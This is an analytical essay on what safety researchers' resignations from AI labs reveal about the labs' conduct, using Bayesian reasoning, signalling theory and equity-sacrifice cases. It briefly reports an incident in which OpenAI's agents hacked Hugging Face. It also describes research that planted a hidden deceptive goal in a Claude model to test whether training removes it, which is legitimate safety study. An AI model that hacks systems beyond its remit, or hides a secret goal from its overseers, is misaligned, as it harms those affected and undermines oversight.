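# What safety researchers' resignations reveal about an AI lab's conduct

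## What an outsider sees when a safety researcher leaves

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains models at or near the limit of what current AI can do. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. They are now large employers; Anthropic had about 5,300 staff when it went public in November 2026, according to The Week's *Anthropic*.

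Each lab employs safety researchers, and much of their work is called alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what people want. In 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described one such project at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, a research scientist there, planned a version of Claude with a harmless public goal and a secret goal to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team would then check whether the usual training method, which rewards answers that human raters prefer, removed the deception. Other safety staff work on misuse. Mrinank Sharma's *Why I Left Anthropic* lists among his projects a study of sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear), defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and one of the first safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

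Since 2020, a number of people have resigned from AI labs and cited safety concerns among their reasons. An outsider who hears of such a resignation has to decide what, if anything, it reveals about the lab. "Leaver" here means a person who resigned, which excludes Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI fired for leaking confidential information. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* describes the circumstances of their firing as disputed. In a public exit, the leaver states their reasons publicly, at the time or later. In a quiet exit, the leaver gives no public explanation, or only a courteous one.

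### What reaches the public

Outsiders usually hear first from the researcher who left. Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, posted his farewell letter on X in February 2026. Two days later Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in a New York Times essay, which Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* summarised. Jacob Coxon announced in a thread on X that he was leaving Anthropic, and Bilal Chughtai explained his departure from Google DeepMind on LinkedIn, as Asianet Newsable reported. Some researchers wait to explain why they left. Shaya Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) gave reasons for quitting Anthropic about three months after the resignation.

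Departing researchers choose what to put in a resignation letter, within limits the lab has set. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for the organisation to let its values govern its actions. In a footnote he named two internal documents in which he had made the point in more detail, and said confidentiality agreements kept him from sharing them. Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics", which is fair, though the footnote partly explains why. An outsider cannot tell from the letter whether the documents describe a serious failure or the ordinary friction of a fast-growing company.

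Interviews sometimes supply what a post leaves out, and they can change its meaning. Coxon wrote on X that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He then told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to win would lead to later, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Mint reported that the post had more than 125 million views, and presumably far fewer people saw the qualification.

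Labs reply to questions about departures briefly or not at all. OpenAI declined to comment when Vox asked about the former employees who had founded Anthropic. The fullest exchange concerns Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind and quit after Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon. Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* reports Turner's account that he sent DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, and that it sat unattended with policy staff until Google signed. *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, reports that a Google spokesperson told Business Insider the company had been receptive to his ideas. Both statements could be accurate, since Google could have welcomed the proposal without acting on it, but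 an outsider cannot settle the matter without the correspondence.

Current staff occasionally respond too, and their responses may differ from the company's position. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead by 2026, replied to Coxon that he was correct.

The leaver's next job is the one item outsiders can check for themselves, although it may take months to appear. Turner said he was unemployed and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. Coxon left the industry, according to the AFP report in Digital Journal, *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). Sharma hoped to take a poetry degree. Ordinary career moves look different. When the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2026, he thanked his colleagues and Hassabis replied with a tribute.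 Noam Shazeer's announcement that he was leaving Google for OpenAI was just as warm, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*, which covers both departures.

A safety researcher's next job can still mislead outsiders about why they left. A researcher who moves to a rival lab may want more money or may think the rival is more careful, and the move looks the same from outside. Anthropic's founders are the extreme case. They left OpenAI, citing safety, and started a direct competitor that has since made most of its employees millionaires. That outcome neither confirms nor refutes the reason they gave in 2021, when the company had no product to sell.

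### Exits from 2020 to 2026

The table briefly gives each person's reason for leaving. The last row covers the engineer Robert O'Callahan. The Financial Express article *'Want future work to be pro-human'* reported his resignation.

| Left | Who | Role and lab | Stated reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Seven future founders of Anthropic | Various posts, often senior, OpenAI | To build a safety-first company from the ground up | Vox |
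| 2024 | Jan Leike | Co-lead of the Superalignment team, OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | NDTV |
| 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist, OpenAI | Disagreement over the handling of safety research (NDTV's account, no quotation) | NDTV |
| 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance and alignment researcher, OpenAI | Lost trust in the leadership's ability to manage superintelligent systems | NDTV |
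| 2024 | William Saunders | Safety researcher, OpenAI | A culture that made thorough safety testing difficult | NDTV |
| 9 February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Head of Safeguards Research, Anthropic | A "world in peril"; pressure to set values aside; a wish to write | Sharma |
| 11 February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | Researcher, OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | Global News |
| June 2026, reasons published 15 July | Alex Turner | AI safety researcher, Google DeepMind | Google's agreement with the Pentagon | Free Press Journal, Antena 3 |
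| About August 2026, letter published 26 November | Shaya Zarkesh | Research infrastructure lead, Anthropic | No longer confident that Anthropic makes the world better off | Zarkesh |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic (earlier OpenAI) | Both labs are racing to self-improving superintelligence | Mint |
| September 2026 | Bilal Chughtai | AGI safety and alignment researcher, Google DeepMind | Capabilities are outrunning alignment research | Asianet Newsable |
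| Late September 2026 | Robert O'Callahan | Engineer on chip-design tools, Google DeepMind | AI is moving too fast and his team's work speeds it up | Financial Express |

Some rows are better supported than others. Most of the 2026 rows are based on something the leaver wrote. The four for 2024 come from a single press round-up, and Sutskever's is the weakest because NDTV attributes a reason to him without quoting him.

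The table is also incomplete. NDTV lists Gretchen Krueger, an OpenAI policy lead who resigned hours before Sutskever and Leike, and Financial Express adds Joe Benton of Anthropic, Josh Engels of Google DeepMind and Caitlin Kalinowski of OpenAI.

At least three of the people in the table did not work on safety. Coxon researched pretraining, the long and expensive first phase of training, when a model acquires its general knowledge. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* explained this correctly but, in the next sentence, placed his exit in a string of resignations by "safety-focused researchers". Zarkesh started in reinforcement learning, where a model improves through trial and reward, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. O'Callahan improved tools for designing chips. People who resign over safety therefore don't always come from safety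 teams, and safety researchers sometimes leave for other reasons. Dylan Scandinaro, an Anthropic safety researcher, left shortly before Sharma and apparently stayed in the industry, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mentions no complaint from him.

A departing researcher's job affects what they could know about the lab. Leike ran a safety team, so his complaint that safety had lost out to products described something he had managed himself. Coxon could see how quickly the models improved and hear what his colleagues said about it, but his work gave him no obvious view of whether Anthropic's safety staff got the people and computing power they asked for. However, as a pretraining researcher he had no safety budget to defend, so nobody can attribute his alarm to a fight over resources.

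### Three explanations for an exit

Conduct means what a lab does, measured against the law, its own stated commitments and what it tells the public. This definition deliberately excludes whether the lab's plan is a good one, because a lab could obey every law and keep every promise while pursuing a plan that a thoughtful employee considers disastrous.

One possible explanation for an exit is misconduct, meaning acts that break the law or a commitment, or that deceive staff, regulators or the public. Part of Turner's account describes what may have been deception. He wrote that senior management had insisted to employees that Google would not sign the Pentagon agreement. Managers deceived their staff if they knew otherwise at the time, but not if they changed their minds afterwards, and Turner's account doesn't establish which happened.

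Another is strategic disagreement, in which the researcher thinks the lab's openly held plan is unwise but doesn't claim that anyone lied or broke a rule. Zarkesh's letter is mostly of this type. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with a sincere founding premise and real sacrifices, but objects that the company's distrust of competitors has become a reason to speed up.

Misconduct and strategic disagreement are hard to tell apart when a lab has changed its own rules. Zarkesh complains that Anthropic removed its commitment to pause its capabilities work unilaterally under certain conditions. Google similarly dropped the pledges not to pursue AI for weapons or mass surveillance from its AI principles in early 2025. A company that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it has not broken the promise, and that standard should apply to both companies or to neither. It becomes misconduct if the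 company keeps telling people that nothing has changed. Turner alleged roughly this in an internal message, contrasting the decision to drop the pledges with Hassabis's assurance to staff that his principles were the same.

Researchers also leave for private reasons, such as tiredness, a better offer, family, or the sense of having finished. Sharma, for example, wrote in his letter that he had achieved what he wanted to at Anthropic.

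These explanations can all be true of one person. O'Callahan left because he thought AI was progressing too fast, disliked his team's aim of making it cheaper, and found it practically impossible to move to a Google project that did not push in the same direction. He left that week because he wanted to be out before a backpacking trip with friends. He had planned the date for some time and called its closeness to the other resignations a coincidence. Turner's complaint also explains when he left. He had been thinking about leaving since February, but believed he would have stayed a few more months if Google had not signed.

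Evidence for one explanation of a resignation is rarely evidence against another. If a critic finds that a researcher had a holiday booked or a new job waiting, the researcher's complaint about the lab may be just as sound. Showing that the researcher was sincere also does not establish that the lab did anything wrong.

### How much an exit should change an outsider's mind

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how far a new observation should shift a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. Suppose the belief in question is that a lab has a serious problem with its conduct. Then

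posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds an outsider would have given before hearing of the exit, and the posterior odds are those the outsider should give afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing such an exit if the lab has the problem, divided by the probability of seeing it if the lab does not.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab has a serious problem. Suppose also that a safety researcher is twice as likely to leave a lab with such a problem as one without. If a researcher leaves, this likelihood ratio of 2 doubles the odds of a problem from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of about 33%. The outsider should be noticeably more worried but still think the lab probably has no such problem.

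Counting cases gives the same result. Imagine fifty labs, ten with a serious problem and forty without. In one year, researchers resign publicly from six of the ten labs with the problem (60%) and twelve of the forty without it (30%). Of the eighteen labs with public resignations, six, or a third, have the problem.

If researchers also resigned from 60% of the sound labs, thirty labs would have had an exit, six with the problem and twenty-four without. The odds that a lab with an exit has the problem would be 1 to 4, the same as before we knew about the exit. The likelihood ratio would be 1, meaning an exit is equally likely whether or not the lab has the problem and so is no evidence either way.

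This happens more easily than one might expect, because labs are big. Suppose, with invented figures, that in any year each safety researcher has a 2% chance of making a public exit at a lab with a serious problem and a 1% chance at a sound one, and that they decide independently. For any one researcher the likelihood ratio is 2. The chance that at least one person leaves publicly depends on how many there are:

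| Safety researchers at the lab | Chance of at least one public exit, serious problem | Chance, no serious problem | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 87% | 63% | 1.4 |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 1.01 |

An outsider learns almost nothing from hearing only that someone quit the largest lab over safety, because someone nearly always does. The outsider needs to know how many people left, out of how many, and what they alleged.

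The drama around a resignation does not help an outsider judge the lab's conduct. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, called Coxon's announcement a fairly innocuous-looking event in which one more AI researcher quit over safety. He thought it spread so widely because recent news had already frightened the public, including the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If he is right, the post would have travelled about as far whether or not Anthropic had broken a single commitment, so its 125 million views have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The poem and four footnotes in Sharma's letter are also uninformative, because they reflect his taste in letters.

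An outsider can learn more from specific claims. Turner's statement that senior managers had promised staff there would be no Pentagon agreement is undramatic, but many of his former colleagues would know if it were false. He would be much less likely to publish it if managers had made no such promise, so it is good evidence that they did. It is much weaker evidence that they meant it at the time.

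## What giving up money shows about a leaver's beliefs

People tend to take a warning more seriously when the person making it has given up money to do so. When Coxon disclosed that he had left Anthropic before he owned any of its shares, Axios' *Scoop* commented that this raised the stakes of his resignation. Economists have worked out when a sacrifice should persuade others and what it should persuade them of, and their answer supports a narrower conclusion than one might expect.

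### Costly signals and cheap talk

The theory began with hiring. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who can't see how productive an applicant will be and has to guess from what the applicant presents. Applicants can't change some of their attributes, such as age, but they can change others, such as education, at a cost. Spence reserved the word "signal" for the ones they can change. A signal helps the employer identify productive applicants only if it costs them less than it costs unproductive ones. If it costs everyone the same, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing.

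His example has two groups of workers, one producing 1 unit of value each and the other 2. Education to level y costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least 1.5, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 they would get without studying. A more productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive workers study, so the employer's guess that educated workers are more productive is correct. Any requirement between 1 and 2 has the same result. If the employer asked for only 0.8, the less productive workers would study too, since 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and education would no longer separate the two groups.

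Spence counted time and psychic costs as well as money, so a leaver who loses close colleagues and work they love gives something up even if they keep every share. He also pointed out that people can signal without thinking of it that way. A researcher who resigns only to get away from the work still gives outsiders some information about what they believe.

Economists call statements that involve no sacrifice cheap talk. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) defines it as plain conversation that binds nobody and doesn't affect anyone's payoff. An employee who tells a reporter that AI is dangerous, and suffers nothing for it, is engaging in cheap talk, and so is a spokesperson who says the lab is proud of its safety record.

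Cheap talk can still be informative if speaker and listener want similar things. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. They found that the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that the receiver does better the more similar their preferences are.

An invented example shows why the reports are coarse. A researcher knows how dangerous a lab's work is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. An outsider wants to respond in exact proportion to the danger, but the researcher wants a response 10 points stronger. The outsider can't rely on precise figures, because if they did, a researcher whose true figure was 40 would say 50. They can rely on a choice between "low" and "high". The researcher says "low" if the danger is under 30 and "high" if it is over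 30, and the outsider responds at the middle of that range, 15 or 65. A researcher at exactly 30 wants a response of 40, midway between 15 and 65, so either word suits them equally. Anyone below 30 is better off saying "low", and anyone above is better off saying "high". If the researcher wanted a response 25 or more points stronger, they would always say "high", and the outsider would learn nothing.

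According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, talk can reveal everything when the two sides' interests coincide, and reveals nothing when one side's gain is the other's loss. Safety researchers and the public presumably fall in between, since neither wants a disaster but a worried researcher may want stricter measures than the public would choose. Most real accusations also carry some risk for the speaker. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and information the listener can verify at the other. Turner's claim about what Google's managers had promised falls between the two.

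### When a researcher would leave

Spence's idea carries over to resignations with a simple model. A researcher believes with probability q that something is seriously wrong. If they leave publicly they lose L, which is mostly equity (company shares or options). They gain R, the reward available outside, which may include status as well as pay. If something really is wrong, they also gain V, the value they put on not taking part and on warning others. They leave if

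q × V > L − R

or equivalently if q > (L − R)/V. An outsider who sees them go, and who knows the other quantities, can conclude that q was above that threshold.

If L = 1.7, V = 3 and R = 0.2, all in millions of dollars, the threshold is (1.7 − 0.2)/3 = 0.5, so the researcher must have thought it more likely than not that something was seriously wrong. If the outside reward R is 1.4 instead, the threshold falls to (1.7 − 1.4)/3 = 0.1. The table applies both thresholds to three imaginary researchers.

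| Researcher's credence (q) | Value of leaving (q × V) | Outside reward 0.2, net loss 1.5 | Outside reward 1.4, net loss 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | Stays | Stays |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | Stays | Leaves |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | Leaves | Leaves |

All three researchers would lose the same amount of equity by leaving, but the worried researcher would lose less overall because they get more in return. This is how the model meets Spence's condition. When the outside reward is 1.4, the mildly worried researcher also leaves, and an outsider can no longer tell the two apart. If the reward equaled the lost equity, anyone with the slightest worry would leave.

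An outsider can often estimate L and sometimes R, but hardly anyone can measure V, which depends on the leaver's values. Someone who would pay $15 million to avoid taking part in a disaster would give up a net $1.5 million at a credence of 0.1. A large sacrifice may therefore come from someone who is nearly sure that something is wrong, or from someone who thinks it fairly unlikely but can't bear the possibility.

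For the same reason, staying does not show that an employee is unworried. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that Hubinger, who still leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes. These three may have more to lose than Coxon did, or they may think they can do more good from inside, which would make V small or negative.

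### Kokotajlo's equity

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. His equity had already vested, meaning he had worked long enough to earn it. OpenAI then asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. He refused, although OpenAI had told departing staff that they would lose their vested equity if they didn't sign.

Resigning did not put the vested equity at risk, but refusing to sign did. The sum therefore measures what he would pay to remain free to criticise OpenAI. He said much the same in a thread that simeon_c had started on the forum LessWrong, adding that he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say and was "a bit scared of media attention". If that was true, he was keeping his options open and had no particular accusation ready to publish. He also doesn't sound like he was counting on fame as a reward.

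The equity Kokotajlo gave up was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the NZ Herald. TIME put it at about $2 million. Kokotajlo said the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth, and he confirmed when asked that this meant giving up 85% and keeping 15%. At $1.7 million and 85%, his family's net worth would have fallen from about $2 million to about $0.3 million.

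Kokotajlo seems to have kept all of his equity in the end. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, describes what happened. Vox published an investigation of OpenAI's exit agreements on 17 May 2024, and the company contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. A later memo to former staff said OpenAI had never cancelled any, whether or not they had signed the agreements.

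What an outsider can infer about Kokotajlo's beliefs depends on the loss he expected when he decided, even though he ended up keeping his money. In his public statement of June 2024, reproduced in full in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he said the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI had made it clear that he would lose the equity in 60 days. He and his wife thought hard about it before he refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he "gambled" the money, which is more accurate than saying he gave it up.

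How much Kokotajlo risked depends on how seriously he took OpenAI's threat. If he was certain that the company would carry it out, L was the full 1.7. If he thought there was an even chance that the company would back down or a court would stop it, L was 0.85, and with V at 3 and R at 0.2, the threshold would drop from 0.5 to about 0.22. Such doubt is reasonable, since another LessWrong commenter thought the clawback would probably not hold up in court. However, Kokotajlo wrote of "the equity I gave up" on 11 May, six days before the Vox article, when he had no obvious reason to exaggerate his loss and no public sign that OpenAI would relent. This suggests he had treated the money as gone.

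Leopold Aschenbrenner faced a similar choice. By his own account, as thezvi summarises it, OpenAI fired him just before his first equity was due to vest. It then offered him the equity, worth close to $1 million, if he would sign the exit documents, and he declined. His refusal is the same kind of evidence about his beliefs as Kokotajlo's, but an outsider can't infer them from his dismissal, which he did not choose.

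Refusing to sign would be weaker evidence now, because OpenAI has promised to leave vested equity alone and an employee who refuses no longer risks losing most of their savings. Compensating leavers would have a similar effect. simeon_c suggested that funders of AI safety work pay Kokotajlo some of what he had lost, to reward him and to encourage others to refuse. Kokotajlo had already decided by then, so the suggestion doesn't weaken the evidence from his refusal. But if future leavers could count on the money, R would rise and the threshold would fall. Each refusal would then be weaker evidence of strong belief, though that may well be worth it because more people would be free to speak.

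### Coxon's unvested shares

Unlike Kokotajlo, Coxon gave up shares he had not yet earned. He told Axios that Anthropic employees had to stay six months before any stock vested and that he left after four. Everyone who quits a job gives up future pay, and a researcher with three years' experience at leading labs could presumably replace much of it by joining another one. Coxon's loss is stronger evidence of his beliefs because he left the industry instead.

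The timing also counts in his favour. He resigned from Anthropic two months before he would have received his first shares. Free Press Journal reports that a week earlier he had arranged a move from pretraining to safety research, so he could have stayed until November without working to make models more capable, collected the shares and then published the same thread.

He has also said that the financial cost barely figured in his decision. The threshold formula only works for people who weigh the money against their worries, so an outsider can't infer much from the amount he gave up. He may have given the money little thought because he felt strongly, as an admirer would assume, or because he was already comfortably off. He still holds equity in OpenAI, and Axios gave no value for either holding.

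Some sceptics suspect that talk of extinction is marketing, because it makes the product sound powerful. Coxon answered that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true, though he still owns OpenAI shares. But he accused both companies of irresponsibility and wants the whole industry to slow down, so he probably isn't trying to raise the price of those shares.

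### The same sum from different people

The same financial loss can hurt one person much more than another. Economists often assume that each halving of a person's wealth hurts about equally. On that assumption, a family that drops from $2 million to $0.3 million has its wealth halved about 2.7 times. Someone with $20 million who loses the same $1.7 million goes through only about an eighth of a halving, so the loss hurts the family roughly twenty times as much. In the model, the richer person's V is larger because they can afford to pay more for a clear conscience. If their V is $30 million and their net loss is $1.5 million, the threshold is only 0.05.

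A leaver may also put a different value on the shares than the reported one. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that his vested equity was a "huge proportion" of his net worth, and that he was stressed about what would happen to it because he could not yet sell it. A researcher who doubts that the shares will hold their price, or who can't sell them for years, gives up less by their own estimate than the reported value.

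How much a leaver gives up often depends more on when they leave than on the size of their grant. Start-ups have traditionally used a vesting cliff, a date before which an employee owns none of the grant. Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* describes the usual arrangement, in which a quarter of the grant vests after the first year. Suppose a grant is worth $4.8 million over four years, or $0.1 million a month. With a one-year cliff, an employee who quits after ten months gets nothing and gives up the $1.2 million that would have vested two months later. Without the cliff, they leave with $1 million and give up only the $0.2 million they would have earned in those two months.

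Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI dropped its waiting period for new staff in December 2025. A new researcher who quits OpenAI after four months should therefore leave with some shares, whereas Coxon left Anthropic with none. Comparisons of exits from the two labs should account for this difference. If employees at both were equally worried, more would probably leave OpenAI early because doing so would cost them less money, and each exit would be weaker evidence of how worried the leaver was.

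Once a vesting date has passed or an employee has sold their shares, leaving costs much less. Axios observed that other researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, and presumably after their stock vested. Very worried and mildly worried employees may both wait for such a date, so an outsider can't tell from the departure how worried someone was. Waiting doesn't show that someone was insincere. A researcher with a family has good reason to stay two more months for a life-changing sum, unless they think their own work in those two months will do serious harm. Long-serving staff may also bear more of the psychic costs that Spence included, because they leave behind more friends and unfinished work.

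### From a sacrifice to a charge of misconduct

It is tempting to move straight from "she gave up a fortune" to "the lab must have done something terrible". Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The leaver gave up something valuable.
2. They would not have done so unless they believed that something was seriously wrong.
3. What they believe to be wrong is the lab's own conduct.
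4. They are right.

If all four claims are true, the lab has a serious conduct problem. Giving up money supports the claims about the leaver's sacrifice and belief, but is little evidence for the others.

Outsiders can check whether a leaver gave up something valuable, given the vesting date and the leaver's other wealth and expectations. Kokotajlo clearly did. Coxon probably did too, though it is hard to say how much he gave up without knowing the value of his shares.

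It is less certain that the leaver believed something was wrong, because people also abandon unvested equity when they are exhausted or miserable. A researcher willing to give up $1.5 million to escape a job they hate will leave even if q is zero. The sacrifice shows only that something mattered more to the leaver than the money, and outsiders depend on the leaver's own words to know what it was. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign narrows the possibilities, because a tired employee with no wish to criticise the company could have signed and kept the equity. His refusal is hard to explain unless he thought he might have something important to say.

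Even a sincere leaver may be worried about AI in general and have no particular complaint about the lab. Mint reports that Coxon called for more coordination between AI companies and suggested that a temporary pause in improving models might be necessary. Both proposals are aimed at the industry as a whole. Someone with this view would have reason to leave even a well-run lab, so their resignation is weak evidence about how the lab is run.

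Kokotajlo was more specific in an email to his team, writing that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. But his forecasts had also changed. Before he joined, he had expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human can) around 2050. By June 2024 he gave it an even chance of arriving by 2027, and he put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. Such a large change in his timeline might have made him lose confidence in OpenAI even if the company's conduct had stayed the same.

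A leaver's next job sometimes helps show whether they objected to the lab or to building frontier AI in general. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 over its safety culture, later joined Anthropic, according to AIWI. This suggests that he objected to OpenAI in particular. However, a well-paid job at a rival also raises R, which makes the exit weaker evidence of strong belief. When a leaver abandons the industry, their sacrifice is more convincing, but it is less clear that the lab itself was the reason.

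Giving up money to leave does not show that the leaver is right. Spence noted that a signal can be informative about one ability and not another, because how hard it is to send may depend on the first and not the second. Similarly, leaving is easier for people who believe something is wrong, whether or not they are correct. A mistaken researcher and a well-informed one who are equally worried will make the same sacrifice.

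Suppose two labs have 100 researchers each, and only one lab has a serious problem. At that lab, 60 researchers have a credence above 0.1 that their lab has a serious problem, and 20 have a credence above 0.5. At the sound lab, the numbers are 40 and 2. If leaving costs little and everyone above 0.1 goes, an exit is 1.5 times as likely at the lab with the problem. If leaving costs a lot and only those above 0.5 go, it is ten times as likely. The high cost makes each exit much better evidence, but only because strong worry is more common at the lab with the problem. If instead ten researchers at each lab had a credence above 0.5 because they were already worried when they were hired, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and their exits would be no evidence of a problem even if each gave up $1.7 million.

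A lab's defenders can fairly argue that because labs recruit safety researchers from among people who already think AI is dangerous, some will resign in distress however well the lab behaves. The New York Times noted that some of the former OpenAI employees who spoke out in 2024 had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose critics accuse it of promoting doomsday scenarios. But people who arrived worried and took the job anyway must have judged the lab acceptable when they joined. Kokotajlo said he joined hoping OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its systems improved, but that it never did. He could observe this from inside but could not have known it as a new recruit. If his account is accurate, it is evidence about OpenAI, though whether it amounts to misconduct depends on what the company had promised.

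Because Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's paperwork, he could say openly that the company had asked him to. Vox then published the documents, so anyone could judge OpenAI's conduct by the terms without first deciding whether Kokotajlo was sincere or how much he had given up.

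## When the company changes and the employee does not

OpenAI kept its exit paperwork private until Vox published it, but much of what other departing researchers object to was public from the start. OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT on its own website, and the Pentagon confirmed its agreement with Google. A researcher who resigns over a decision that is already public may reveal only that they and the company now want different things.

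The best innocent explanation a lab can offer for losing safety staff is mission mismatch, a gap between what an employee joined to do and what the company now does. For example, a researcher joins a small research organisation that wants to make AI safe. Training larger models costs more than donors will pay, so the organisation starts selling products and signing government contracts, and it announces each step. Its managers may even be right that a lab without customers would have no influence over how AI develops. But the researcher no longer has the job they accepted, and leaves even though nobody has lied or broken a rule.

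A company can have reasonable grounds for such a change. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out a plan to test ads on the free version and on an $8-a-month plan, so that more people could use ChatGPT with fewer limits. A few days later the finance chief, Sarah Friar, said OpenAI's mission was AGI "for the benefit of humanity, not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). Hitzig, who resigned over the ads, accepted part of this. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) noted that she did not think ads were bad in themselves and knew that models were expensive to run.

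### How organisations sort their staff

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed an account, now known as attraction-selection-attrition, of how an organisation's staff come to resemble one another. People apply to organisations that seem to suit them (attraction), employers pick the applicants who seem to suit the organisation (selection), and people who turn out not to suit it leave (attrition). Over time, the shared character of those who remain defines the organisation.

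Schneider used this process to explain why organisations become uniform, but it also replaces one kind of employee with another when an organisation changes its business. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, 30 of whom would never have joined a product company. The lab becomes a product company, and each year two-thirds of the remaining members of that group leave. The lab loses 20 researchers in the first year, about 7 in the second and 2 in the third, and it fills the vacancies with people who knew it was a product company when they applied. An outsider counting resignations would see a crisis and then a recovery, although the lab behaved identically in all three years.

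In 2024, OpenAI seemed to be partway through this process. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that most employees seemed content and that outsiders still badly wanted jobs there, even as several safety staff left.

This kind of sorting mostly removes people who joined before the change, so how long someone worked at a company helps show whether it explains their resignation. Coxon quit Anthropic after four months, and it was already a large commercial company when he arrived. It can't have changed much in that time, so something else must explain his exit, such as what he learned inside or a change in his own views.

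The evidence for Schneider's account is mixed. *Do People Make the Place?* tested the attraction step by asking participants to choose between job offers from two organisations. If people sort themselves by personality, the two groups should have differed clearly. They differed in their need for achievement but not in any other need the researchers measured. Sorting may well be stronger in AI safety, where worry about AI is close to a job requirement, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that sorting is strong in every workplace.

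Researchers have studied fit at work far more than they have tested Schneider's full cycle. *Consequences of Individuals’ Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005) pooled 172 studies of how well people matched their job, organisation, group or supervisor, with outcomes ranging from whether applicants found an employer attractive to how long people stayed. *A quantitative review of the relationship between person–organization fit and behavioral outcomes* provides the most direct finding on actual quitting. It pooled studies of fit with the organisation and found a weak to moderate relationship with turnover.

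Psychologists conventionally call a correlation of about 0.1 weak and one of about 0.3 moderate. Suppose half of a company's staff fit well and half fit badly, and a fifth of all staff leave over some period. If the correlation between poor fit and leaving were 0.1, 16% of the staff who fit well would leave, compared with 24% of those who fit badly. If it were 0.3, 8% and 32% would leave. So even with a correlation of 0.3, about two-thirds of the badly fitting staff would stay, and with a correlation of 0.1, two in five leavers would have fitted well.

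Google's experience in 2026 is consistent with this. More than 600 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified AI work. When Turner published his essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) in July, he knew of only one other person who had left over the Pentagon deal. Mismatch makes people more likely to leave, but it usually isn't enough by itself.

The same review found that the strength of the relationship depended on how researchers measured fit. Researchers can ask employees whether they feel they fit, or compare employees' values with a separate description of the company's. Employees who are unhappy for another reason may well say they don't fit. A resignation letter is also a self-report, written when the author has most reason to find a gap between themselves and the company, so outsiders should check it against what the company changed.

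### Why safety teams lose people even at a careful lab

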